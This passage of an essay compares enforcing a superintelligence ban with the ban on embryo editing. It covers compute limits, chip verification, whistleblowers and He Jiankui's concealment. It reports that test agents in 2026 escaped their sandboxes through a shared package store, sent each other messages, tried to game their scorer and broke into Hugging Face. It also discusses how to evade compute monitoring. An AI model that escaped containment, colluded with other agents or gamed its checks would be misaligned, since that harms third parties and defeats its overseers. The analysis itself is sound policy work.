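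Sixteen such chips perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP, the level where the draft's prohibition begins, would take 63 million seconds, or two years. A run of 10^22 FLOP, below which the draft requires no approval, would take a week. The same calculation gives the times for larger clusters and for a run of 10^27 FLOP. The 10^27 run represents a project somewhat beyond the frontier of early 2026, by which time the largest runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take.

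| H100-equivalents | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 117 days |

With today's methods, then, nobody could train a frontier model on a legal number of unmonitored chips. One reason Scher and colleagues didn't set a lower limit is that small clusters are much harder to find than large ones. They think authorities could easily locate a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They also wanted to avoid restricting hobbyists, and very few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips.

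Somebody might train a model across many small sites linked over the internet. Matching a cluster of 100,000 chips would take 6,250 sites with 16 chips each, and slow connections would waste some of their capacity. Linking the sites would break the agreement, but each would look legal on its own. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods for this kind of training. Barnett, who also worked on the draft agreement, suggests a tighter cap on memory at unmonitored sites, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent adversary might disguise that traffic.

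### How quickly better methods wear the limit down

All of these times assume that a model of a given ability will need as much compute in the future as it does now. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, the rate the draft takes from a 2024 study, a project that needs 10^27 FLOP today would need 10^24 after 6.3 years, and a defector could do it on 16 chips.

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, has since raised the figure. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year, counting every stage of training, and an 80 per cent chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates about sixfold a year by comparing models across many tests. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* counts only the models that reached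 each level of ability with the least compute, and finds that the compute needed halves every two months.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Estimate | Years for 10^27 to shrink to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | Epoch AI, low end | 10 |
| 3× | Scher and colleagues | 6.3 |
| 6× | Epoch AI, comparison across tests | 3.9 |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 3 |
| 50× | Epoch AI, high end | 1.8 |
| 60× | MIRI | 1.7 |

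Replacing the threefold figure with Ho's best guess therefore cuts the time from more than six years to three. The run would still take two years on 16 chips, but a defector who started eight months later would need less than a quarter of the compute and would finish about eleven months sooner, roughly four years from now.

Ho doesn't put much trust in any single number. AI companies rarely publish how much compute they used, so some trend lines are based on only a handful of models. Developers also tune their models to do well on the tests that researchers use to measure progress. Another researcher has argued that the method in one of Ho's earlier papers could have overstated the rate as much as ninefold, and Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

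A defector with 16 chips may also progress more slowly than the industry has, because some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the transformer's advantage over an older network design, the LSTM, was 6.3-fold for a run of 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold for one of 3 × 10^16, and kept growing with scale. Ho calculates from the same paper that progress for runs of about 10^23 FLOP was only 2.23-fold a year, which would stretch the three years to more than eight. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so that figure depends on a very long extrapolation. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that some innovations are useless or even harmful at small scales.

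Part of the measured progress also comes from copying. A developer can use little compute to train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities for 3 per cent of the training compute. Under a ban, a defector could still copy the models that existed when the ban began, but nobody would be lawfully training stronger ones. Matching those existing models would still take little compute, but the compute needed to surpass them would probably fall more slowly than Ho's figure implies.

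The draft's restrictions on research would slow progress further if they worked. Barnett thinks they could become much less effective once AI systems can do AI research themselves, because governments could no longer rely on interviewing a few thousand researchers and would have to check what every large group of chips was being used for.

### Taking the project abroad

Fertility doctors have already shown that they can avoid a national ban by treating patients abroad. John Zhang, whose team achieved a pregnancy in 2003 that led China to tighten its guidelines, later ran a clinic in New York. He treated a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, a disease caused by faulty mitochondria. His team moved the chromosomes from the mother's egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria and fertilised it. American law prevents the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering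 an application for such a treatment, so Zhang had the embryo transferred in Mexico, where, he told *New Scientist*, "there are no rules". The boy was born in April 2016. In August 2017 the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the technique in the United States, but by then a clinic in Kyiv was offering a related procedure to infertile women.

Zhang did not edit any genes, but anyone who wants to edit embryos can take the same route. The 2020 survey found that about 70 countries clearly prohibited heritable editing, but it left out roughly half of the world's countries. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive, a San Francisco startup researching embryo editing, had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Such a project is easy to move because a frozen embryo fits in a small flask of liquid nitrogen, the patient can take a scheduled flight, and any competent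 IVF clinic has most of the equipment.

A cluster of 100,000 chips with a 70-megawatt power supply is much harder to move than a flask, but smugglers can move the chips in batches. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025. The lower figure is less than one per cent of the world's stock, yet a single owner who gathered that many chips in one place could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 117 days. For this reason, Barnett and colleagues worry more about the number of untracked chips than about their share of the total.

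A developer can rent chips without having them shipped, by sending its code and data to a data centre in another country and downloading the finished model. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), announced a rule against this on 15 November 2026. American export controls already restricted which chips could go to China, but Chinese companies had been able to use restricted chips in data centres in third countries. The announcement uses the term "super intelligence (SI) chips" for the hardware, a much looser use of the word than in the call for a prohibition.

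The rule came into force on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also requires a licence for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the bureau thinks buyers might divert them. Customers with American headquarters can qualify for an exemption from the requirement for those five countries.

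The rule shows that a government can use the chip supply to restrict those it regards as rivals. But the rule applies based on who the customer is, not on the size of the training run. An American company can still train a model of any size at home, and a ban on superintelligence would have to stop that company too. Under the draft agreement, countries outside the coalition could still rent chips inside it, but monitors would check how the chips were used. Scher and colleagues mention a complete ban on such rentals as a possible next step.

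### Which chokepoint is stronger, and for how long

At present a ban on superintelligence would have the stronger chokepoint. To stop a frontier training run, enforcers could begin with TSMC, ASML and a few memory makers, which could cut off most of the supply of new chips, and with the fairly small number of large data centres that hold most of the existing ones. Stopping a second He Jiankui depends on hundreds of clinics at home, and clinics in every country that has no clear prohibition, noticing that they are being lied to. No government has tried to use control over chips and data centres against its own leading companies, which is where a ban would need it most, so its strength there is untested.

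Ho's best guess is that the advantage would last about three years from today for a project that now needs 10^27 FLOP, if research continued at its present pace. At a tenfold yearly improvement, each factor of ten in the compute required for superintelligence adds or removes one year, so a project needing 10^29 FLOP would be out of reach of 16 chips for five years and one needing 10^26 for two. A small defector would probably take longer, because it would gain less from improvements that favour large runs. A defector with a few thousand smuggled chips would need much less time.

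The chip chokepoint also covers only training. Barnett notes that a model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so controlling large clusters would do little once somebody had released a dangerous model. Control of embryo editing through clinics is weaker, but it does not erode in the same way, because even with tools that make the injection more accurate, an edited embryo still needs a uterus and somebody to transfer it.

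Governments could briefly delay the loss of control over chips by lowering the limit. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible new limit. At Ho's rate, halving the limit would add less than four months, and inspectors would have to find clusters half the size.

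## How a secret project comes to light

Clinics and chip suppliers can refuse only the projects they know about. According to the court, the doctors who transferred He Jiankui's embryos never learned that he had edited them, so it was a journalist who discovered the trial. By then the twins were about a month old. The embryos had been transferred about nine months earlier, and investigators think the project began in June 2016, 29 months before the journalist's discovery.

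### A rumour and a registry entry

Antonio Regalado, a reporter for *MIT Technology Review*, travelled to China in October 2018 to learn what its scientists planned to do with edited embryos, and hoped to find any secret project to make a gene-edited baby. He started with Junjiu Huang, who in 2015 had been the first to report editing human embryos in a dish. Huang thought it unlikely that anyone was trying to start a clinical trial. None of the other scientists he interviewed expected a baby soon, and they pointed to the 2003 guidelines.

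A graduate student in He's laboratory had already emailed Kiran Musunuru, a gene-editing specialist at the University of Pennsylvania, with questions about mouse experiments. The student wrote that the team would show whether editing embryos was "efficient and safe". Regalado later called the interest in safety the giveaway, in *Years before CRISPR babies, this man was the first to edit human embryos* (MIT Technology Review, 2018). Researchers destroy laboratory embryos after a few days, so safety matters only to someone planning a pregnancy.

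He Jiankui published the evidence himself because he wanted a paper in *Nature*, which requires authors to register any human trial before they submit. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019), he posted a description of the trial in China's clinical trial registry on 8 November 2018, together with the ethics approval and genetic data on the twins. Cohen adds that he did not tell his publicist, Ryan Ferrell, that he was doing this. By about 19 November *Nature* had the manuscript, and its editors at first thought it worth sending to reviewers.

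Regalado had heard rumours about work in Shenzhen, found the entry and published his story on 25 November. *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) reported genetic tests on fetuses as late as 24 weeks, but Regalado could not tell whether anyone had given birth. When telephoned, He Jiankui declined to comment. A few hours later the Associated Press (AP) reported the twins' birth. The next day *Nature* dropped the manuscript because He's university had denied knowing about the research.

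The AP could report the birth so quickly because its journalists had been working on the story for weeks. One of its photographers took pictures in He's laboratory on 10 October. The AP's *Global exclusive on one of the most important and controversial claims* explains that the agency would not publish until He shared data that independent experts could check, since the claim might have been a hoax. The AP sent the manuscript in confidence to at least three senior American researchers, including Musunuru, who was appalled but could not tell his family why at Thanksgiving dinner. Undark's *With Announcement of Gene-Edited Babies, Ethical Questions Abound* (2018) reports that Regalado asked on Twitter whether the AP had kept the news quiet in He's interests. The AP's caution was reasonable, but it meant that journalists and outside experts also knew about the trial before the public did.

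Once the story was out, anyone with access to the twins could have tested whether they had been edited. An edit made in an early embryo is copied into the cells that grow from it, and a laboratory can look for it in a drop of blood. The test is possible even before birth, and He's team read the twins' DNA from their mother's blood during the pregnancy. But investigators have to know which family to approach and be willing to publish. A year after the news broke, Carroll told MIT Technology Review that, as far as he knew, nobody had reported taking a blood sample to confirm the edit. Later that month the court stated that three edited children existed, but it gave no genetic data.

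### The people who already knew

Ferrell has listed about sixty people outside the study who knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing before the news broke, a group Ferrell calls the circle of trust. Cohen traced many of them, including a Nobel laureate, business executives, and scientists who had helped write the American academies' 2017 report on gene editing. In a text message, He Jiankui mentioned discussing the announcement date with an official whom two people close to him identified as a deputy mayor of Shenzhen's Nanshan district.

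Many of the people who knew of the project objected, but only to He Jiankui himself. Stephen Quake, his former supervisor at Stanford, advised against the experiment, then urged him to follow proper ethical procedures, and in April 2018 congratulated him on the pregnancy. Craig Mello, the Nobel laureate, told him that he was risking the child's health and asked not to be "kept in the loop". Steve Lombardi, a businessman, thought the technology too crude to use safely, but still approached investors about a company for "genetic medical tourism" that He wanted to set up. Rudolf Jaenisch, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the idea "nuts". According to MIT Technology Review, He then told Jaenisch nothing more. Objecting in private could therefore keep a critic from learning whether the project had gone ahead.

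The best opportunity to stop the project came in January 2018, when Matthew Porteus, a Stanford paediatrician, spent more than half an hour telling He why the plan was wrong. Porteus assumed he had talked He out of it, but one embryo transfer had already failed, and the transfer that led to the twins took place around February. If Porteus had alerted someone with the power to intervene, the twins might never have been born.

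People who heard about the first pregnancy in April 2018 were too late to prevent that birth, but they may have had time to prevent the third child's. If the second woman gave birth around August 2019, her embryo transfer took place in the autumn of 2018, about six months after He began telling people about the first pregnancy.

*Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (Kofler, 2019) reports that the scientists who have spoken publicly described feeling uneasy and said they kept quiet because they were uncertain about He Jiankui's intentions. That is a fair defence for some of them, because He asked Porteus and the Stanford bioethicist William Hurlbut for advice without telling either that the trial was under way. Hurlbut also hoped that staying close to He would slow him down. The defence is weaker for anyone who had heard about a pregnancy. The scientists also had no obvious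 place to send a report, so *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* (Schaefer, Labude and colleagues, 2020) proposed creating one.

Most of what the public knows about the circle comes from journalists, and the official inquiries have added little. Stanford reviewed the conduct of Quake, Hurlbut and Porteus and cleared all three without publishing any details. Rice University investigated Michael Deem, He's doctoral supervisor, who attended the first consent meeting, but it had announced no conclusion by December 2019. Deem's lawyers deny that he met the parents of the edited children. The president of He's university wrote to Stanford accusing Quake of giving instructions for the experiment. The university had also promised an independent international committee, but none had met when Cohen published in August 2019. Guangdong's investigators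 released neither their names nor their documents.

If each of the sixty insiders had had an independent 5 per cent chance of alerting the authorities, the chance of at least one report would have been about 95 per cent. Cohen describes nobody who did so, although somebody evidently talked enough to start the rumours that Regalado heard. Each person's chance may have been far below 5 per cent. Or they may have stayed silent for shared reasons, such as loyalty to a colleague, doubt about what he meant to do and the lack of anywhere to report, in which case sixty insiders were little more likely to produce a report than a handful would have been.

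### What monitors could see of a secret training run

An edited child is proof of an offence in a way that a trained model is not. Inspectors who obtained the model file could test what the model can do, but an offence under a compute limit depends on how somebody trained it, so they would need evidence about the chips and the work the chips did.

Two technical reports examine how governments might get that evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from the research institute RAND, divides the task into four checks. Inspectors must establish that a developer described its work truthfully, that the work obeyed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else on a large scale, and that no large stock of chips is missing from the declarations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart,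 2024) focuses on locating chips and detecting large training runs. Aaron Scher later led the drafting of the agreement discussed in the previous sections. Both reports assume a violator with the resources of a state.

Scher and Thiergart would begin with chip records, because looking for buildings is harder. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and probably only a small fraction hold AI chips, but fewer than twenty plants make the most advanced chips. With a register like the one in the draft agreement, inspectors could check a random sample of chips in person. The register would not show what the chips were computing, and it would leave out unregistered chips. That is a serious gap, because millions were sold before anyone began counting.

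Power and satellite data might help find those chips. Large AI data centres use an unusual amount of electricity for their size and often have their own substations. Satellites can photograph construction and detect escaping heat in infrared. But neither method shows what kind of computers are inside, and a government that expected surveillance could disguise a site. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement. Scher and Thiergart think searching for buildings might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, far above the draft agreement's limit of 16.

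At a declared site, inspectors could count the chips, install cameras and compare the building with its plans to rule out hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear facilities. To find out what the chips had been doing, they could use compute accounting. The owner lists every job, and inspectors rerun random parts of the listed jobs on computers that both sides trust to see whether the results match. They then add up the chip time the jobs needed, compare it with the total available, using power meters to estimate how hard the chips had worked, and ask the owner to explain any large gap.

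Small gaps in monitoring are a problem when the legal limit is low. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. At the chip speed the draft agreement assumes, 4 per cent of that is enough for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, where the draft's prohibition begins. Inspectors would have to account for more than 96 per cent of the site's chip-hours to rule out one such run. Baker and colleagues concede that outside sensors are imprecise, and they designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the draft's limit.

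Mechanisms built into the chips could give a closer view. A chip could reply to signals from servers in known places, and the delay would give its rough location. It could also keep a signed record of the programs it had run. These mechanisms are the only channel that observes the computation directly, but they depend on the chip's own security. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken security features made by leading chip companies, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand attacks by a capable state. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing existing chips would cost $120 billion for just 4 million H100s.

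All of these methods except the satellites need some cooperation from the state under inspection. Intelligence agencies need none, which makes them essential in a search for undeclared sites. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. But an agency may not be able to show its evidence without exposing its sources, and countries with weak intelligence services would have to trust countries with stronger ones.

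Interviews and whistleblowers can supply evidence for all four of Baker and colleagues' checks, because people in different jobs know about different parts of a project. An engineer may know that a declared training run never happened, and an electrician may know about a building that is missing from the register. Governments could start using both sources almost immediately, but a violator can limit the project to a small, loyal group and keep everyone else ignorant. Better lie detectors would make interviews more useful, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

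### Four channels and one lie

Baker and colleagues want several of these channels to operate at once, so that one catches what another misses. Suppose, for illustration, that there are four independent channels and each catches 40 per cent of violations. The chance that all four miss a violation is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13 per cent, so together they catch about 87 per cent.

Having several channels of detection does not help if a single deception can defeat them all. He Jiankui used a forged approval and substitute blood donors to deceive the hospital, the testing laboratory and the doctors, all of whom relied on information from his team.

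| Channels defeated by one deception | Channels still working | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 87% |
| 1 | 3 | 78% |
| 2 | 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 1 | 40% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% |

The same thing could happen with chips. Inspections, cameras and power meters all operate at declared sites, so one false register entry that left out a cluster would make all three useless for detecting it. A fourth check at declared sites would not help. If only one channel still worked, adding a second that did not depend on the register would raise the chance of detection from 40 to 64 per cent.

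Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator will choose to face whichever of the four checks is least likely to expose it, so the whole system is roughly as good as its weakest check. If inspectors caught 87 per cent of violations at declared sites and searches found only 40 per cent of undeclared sites, a violator would build an undeclared site, and the overall detection rate would be about 40 per cent. This assumes that hiding a site is no harder than cheating at a known one. It would probably be much harder, because the violator would have to obtain untracked chips and a secret power supply.

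Deception on that scale also needs accomplices. Someone with experience of chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because it requires several approvals. Each additional deception therefore gives more people something to report. He Jiankui's forgeries, by contrast, reduced the number of people who knew what he was doing.

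### The witnesses to a secret laboratory

He Jiankui needed a clinic, doctors, couples and colleagues to produce a child, but few of them were likely to report him. The doctors did not know about the editing. The couples did, but they had received a treatment the rules denied them and had strong reasons to protect their privacy. The colleagues who injected and grew the embryos were committing the same offence.

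A frontier AI company has employed far more people who understand what it is doing than He did. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues add the people who build and maintain data centres, suppliers, finance staff and the officials who give the orders. Some of these people, like He's doctors, would not know what they were working on, because a technician who replaces a faulty chip has no reason to know what it is computing.

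However, fewer people may understand the work. Baker and colleagues note that AI models are getting better at software engineering and AI research, and that automation could reduce the staff a project needs. A company or government might then run a forbidden project with fewer employees who could recognise and report it. This is an inference, and it may not hold for every company, since one that needs less labour for each project could run more projects with the same staff.

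Even if AI does all the engineering, Baker and colleagues think some people may remain, including executives, construction workers and the staff who supervise AI systems. They suggest requiring developers to train the AI systems that do the engineering to refuse forbidden work and report it. A violator could have that training removed, but whoever removed it could become a witness. Relying on this safeguard would be risky for a project run by a few committed people, the kind most likely to remove the training.

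### What insiders would need

The people He Jiankui confided in needed a duty to report and someone to report to. In *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?*, Greely (2019) called on scientific leaders to "enforce deterrence" and "create disclosure". That year, an expert panel proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) keep a registry of gene-editing experiments and that journals refuse papers from unregistered projects. The WHO was also considering what role whistleblowers might play.

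A registry would be less useful for exposing a secret superintelligence project. He Jiankui's experiment came to light through China's clinical trial registry, where he had listed it because he wanted to publish in a leading journal. A company or state breaking a ban on superintelligence would have no need to publish, and it could keep the model for internal use, where outsiders could not test it.

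A duty to report transfers better to a ban on superintelligence, and a compute limit would make the duty easier to follow. Porteus had to judge whether He Jiankui would carry out the plan he had described. An engineer would need to know only that a training run had passed the limit or that a cluster was missing from the register. The duty would also have to cover outsiders such as investors and advisers, because they made up much of He's circle.

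Many employees would not know enough to recognise a violation on their own, so Baker and colleagues suggest showing each of them the parts of the employer's declaration that concern their work. Someone who had spent three months on a project missing from the declaration would notice at once. The same approach would have caught He Jiankui if anyone had shown the hospital's ethics committee the form with its members' signatures.

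Whistleblowers have to be protected before they report anything. Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, employers would regularly send relevant staff to an office that the inspectors control, and every visit would be equally long, so that a long conversation would not identify a whistleblower. The two sides would agree in advance what employees could disclose, to protect trade secrets. Governments could offer asylum, or money if other evidence confirmed the report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines they help secure, awarded about $600 million in 2023.

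These measures would probably work best against a company breaking the law of its own country, where a court can punish retaliation. In a secret state programme, the employer controls the police and could select staff for loyalty and watch them closely. The scientists in the United States who kept quiet about He Jiankui did so without facing such pressure. Other governments would therefore have to rely mainly on their own intelligence agencies and on tracking the chips.

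## How soon harm appears and whether it can be undone

Discovering a secret project helps only if there is still harm to prevent. Harm may appear long after a ban is broken, and it may become irreversible before or after either point. He Jiankui's offence was complete when the edited embryos were transferred, about eight months before the twins were born. Any harm to their health may take decades to appear, and it is limited to the three edited children and their descendants. Some researchers fear that superintelligence could harm everyone within months and leave nobody able to reverse the damage. Others expect problems to develop slowly enough for people to correct them.

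### After the embryo transfer

Before a clinic transfers an edited embryo to a woman's uterus, anyone with authority over the clinic can prevent harm to a child by keeping the embryo in the freezer. After the transfer, only the woman can decide whether to continue the pregnancy, so an inspector could do little to prevent the birth, even if they arrived the next day.

The exposure in November 2018 therefore came too late for the twins and, probably by a few weeks, for the third child, but it did stop the trial. Laursen (2018), in *Chinese Scientist Defends His Gene-edited Babies*, reported that He told the Hong Kong summit he had paused the study. Five of the couples had not yet conceived, and nobody knows how many more births there would have been.

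A ban on heritable editing can still work if it misses the first offence but prevents later ones, because each offence harms one family and does not make the next one harder to stop.

### What is known about the three children

Wang and Yang (2019), who work on gene editing at institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, examined the data that He Jiankui presented in Hong Kong. In *Gene-edited babies*, they assumed for the sake of argument that the data were genuine. Lulu had one normal copy of CCR5 and one copy missing 15 letters of DNA. Cells read a gene three letters at a time, so losing 15 removes five of the protein's building blocks and leaves the rest in order. The shortened protein may still work, or it may do something new, which would be harder to predict than a simple loss of function. Nana had changes in both copies.

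Tests by He's team had already given reason for concern, because 12 of 19 edited embryos still contained an unedited copy of the gene. An embryo has so few cells that a laboratory must copy their DNA many times before reading it, and the copying introduces errors that look like mutations. Wang and Yang add that cutting DNA can delete or rearrange long stretches of a chromosome at the intended site, and that no single method finds every kind of damage.

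Any harm from losing CCR5 itself may well come through infections, because mice without the gene are more vulnerable to several viruses. People who inherit the natural CCR5 deletion are generally healthy, but it is very rare outside Europe, and Wang and Yang knew of nobody in Chinese populations with two copies. Its effects are hard to measure even in large groups where it is common. In June 2019 two researchers at Berkeley, using British records on 409,693 people, reported that those with two copies were about 20 per cent more likely to die before 76. They withdrew the paper within months because of an error in the genetic data. Three children are too few to settle much about the effects of their variants, which are rare or entirely new.

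Cancer could take even longer to appear. *CRISPR‐Cas9 and precision editing technologies linking functional genomics to clinical translation*, a 2026 review of gene editing as a treatment for disease, warns that a rare harmful mutation may have no visible effect until much later, for instance after the cells carrying it have outgrown the others.

The twins turned eight in October 2026. The third child, whom researchers call Amy, is about seven. Most of what the public has heard about their health comes from He Jiankui. In Michigan Public's *His baby gene editing shocked ethicists. Now he's in the lab again* (2023), he said they were living normally but declined to say whether the editing had harmed them. In *The CRISPR children, episode 1*, Marx describes spending three years on an article about the children's health for *Nature Biotechnology* and says that many scientists refused to talk.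 The article, part of which appears in the Center for Genetics and Society's *The CRISPR children*, says that current technology may not reveal all the risks. No independent doctor appears to have published an examination of any of the three children.

He Jiankui promised long-term follow-up, but Wang and Yang could find no details of who would pay for it or take responsibility if a child fell ill. In 2022 researchers in China proposed a health institute to look after just these three children, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law* describes later, stricter guidelines in South Africa, which require researchers to monitor anyone born after embryo editing for life. Such monitoring would reveal harm sooner, but it would also turn people who never agreed to the experiment into lifelong research subjects.

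Better tools may reduce the risk. In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli, a geneticist at Columbia University, reported altering two sites in the DNA of human embryos by base editing, which changes single letters without cutting through both strands. The team did not try to produce a child. Tangermann (2026) explains in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* that the team wanted to avoid the damage done by earlier attempts with CRISPR. In August 2026 Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, still cited mosaicism and unintended changes as reasons to wait at least ten years.

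James Hughes, a bioethicist interviewed in Gizmodo's *When Will Genetically Modifying Our Children Go Mainstream?*, objects that every new treatment carries unforeseeable risks, and that gene therapy should not have to meet an impossibly higher standard than the rest of medicine. His argument is reasonable for a child who would otherwise inherit a fatal disease, but it doesn't justify He Jiankui's experiment, because the volunteers did not need the edit to have children without HIV.

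### Keeping an edit out of the next generation

The twins' eggs carry the changes too, as National Geographic (2019) pointed out. Kerry Bowman, another bioethicist Gizmodo interviewed, worries about unexpected problems that would pass from generation to generation. The edit is permanent for the children, because nobody can remove it from every cell of a living person, but it need not be permanent for their descendants.

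If Lulu wants to have children without passing on the edit, she could use IVF and have the embryos tested, as couples with inherited diseases already do, then choose one without the edit. Each of her eggs has an even chance of carrying her normal copy of the gene, so with five embryos, the chance that at least one is free of the edit is 97 per cent. Nana has no normal copy, so any child she conceived with her own eggs would inherit an altered copy from her and, presumably, a normal one from the father. That child could then use the same method to avoid passing on the edit.

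Unintended changes elsewhere in the genome would make this harder. Each additional change on a different chromosome halves the share of unaffected embryos. If Lulu had two such changes as well as the edit, only one embryo in eight would be free of all three, and five embryos would give her a 49 per cent chance of finding one. The embryologist can look only for changes that somebody has already identified, and because of mosaicism, a blood sample may not show which changes her eggs carry. To avoid passing on the changes, Lulu would have to go through IVF because of an experiment she did not choose, and nobody could require her to do so.

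Even without screening, the edits would not spread far unless they gave carriers an advantage. If everyone in the family had two children, a person with one altered copy would pass it to one child on average. Lulu's edit would have about one carrier in each generation, and Nana's would have about two.

### Why loss of control might be permanent

Creating an AI model is at first easier to reverse than editing a baby's genes, because the developer can delete the model. Supporters of a ban worry about a model that could prevent its own deletion, or one that somebody has already copied beyond the developer's reach.

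Scher and colleagues argue that people would get no second chance with superintelligence. Once AI can do AI research without human help, each generation of models could build a better one, and they think this loop could produce systems far beyond human ability within months or a few years. They cite independent experts whose median dates for automated research range from 2028 to 2033. Because developers train a model instead of writing it line by line, nobody can simply give it a chosen goal. Current models sometimes lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent this.

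A system with the wrong goals and enough ability would have reason to stop people from shutting it down or building a rival. Scher and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to human extinction, either because the system intended it or as a side effect of pursuing another goal. They expect the hardest safety problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If they are right, engineers could not study such a failure and then build a safer system, as they do after aircraft crashes.

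None of these steps is certain, and Scher and colleagues do not claim that they are. In one survey they cite, 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI better than people at every task would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 per cent risk is far more than governments accept from nuclear power stations.

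Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that any of this would happen so fast. In *AI as Normal Technology* they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform manufacturing because owners had to redesign their factories around it. They argue that developers turn new methods into useful products slowly, and that organisations change their habits even more slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish intelligence from power, because even a very clever system can do only as much damage as the access people give it allows. In their view, an AI that pursued its goals destructively would probably reveal this in minor jobs long before anybody trusted it with an important one.

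Narayanan and Kapoor regard a catastrophe caused by an AI with the wrong goals as the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it. They oppose attempts to restrict AI to a few developers, because society would then depend on those developers never failing.

This is a good argument about banks and hospitals, but it helps less with the case a ban has to cover, a defector building a very capable system in secret, because the defector doesn't need customers to adopt it. The argument also assumes that an AI system gets its access from people, and an incident in the summer of 2026 showed that this isn't always true.

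### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. An agent is a model that can take actions on a computer, such as running commands. Nobody had told these agents to attack anyone. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to use a known software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. But the agents could install software packages from a shared store, and they found ways to use it to exchange messages and reach the internet.

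| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents in the store |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet through the store; an OpenAI team notices signs of this activity around the same time |
| 4 July | The agents' traffic crashes the store |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding it, and agents again find ways to exchange messages and reach the internet |
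| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert goes off, and staff begin stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

The dates come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also describes how the agents behaved. It is an outside account by two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher who spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks, and they tried to learn how the test was scored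 so that they could cheat. They had already worked out the hidden strings but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that staff found no sign of tampering with public models and datasets. Staff closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. They also analyzed more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the commercial AI models they tried first refused to process the attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these as Anthropic's models. Hugging Face switched to an open Chinese model that it could run itself and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

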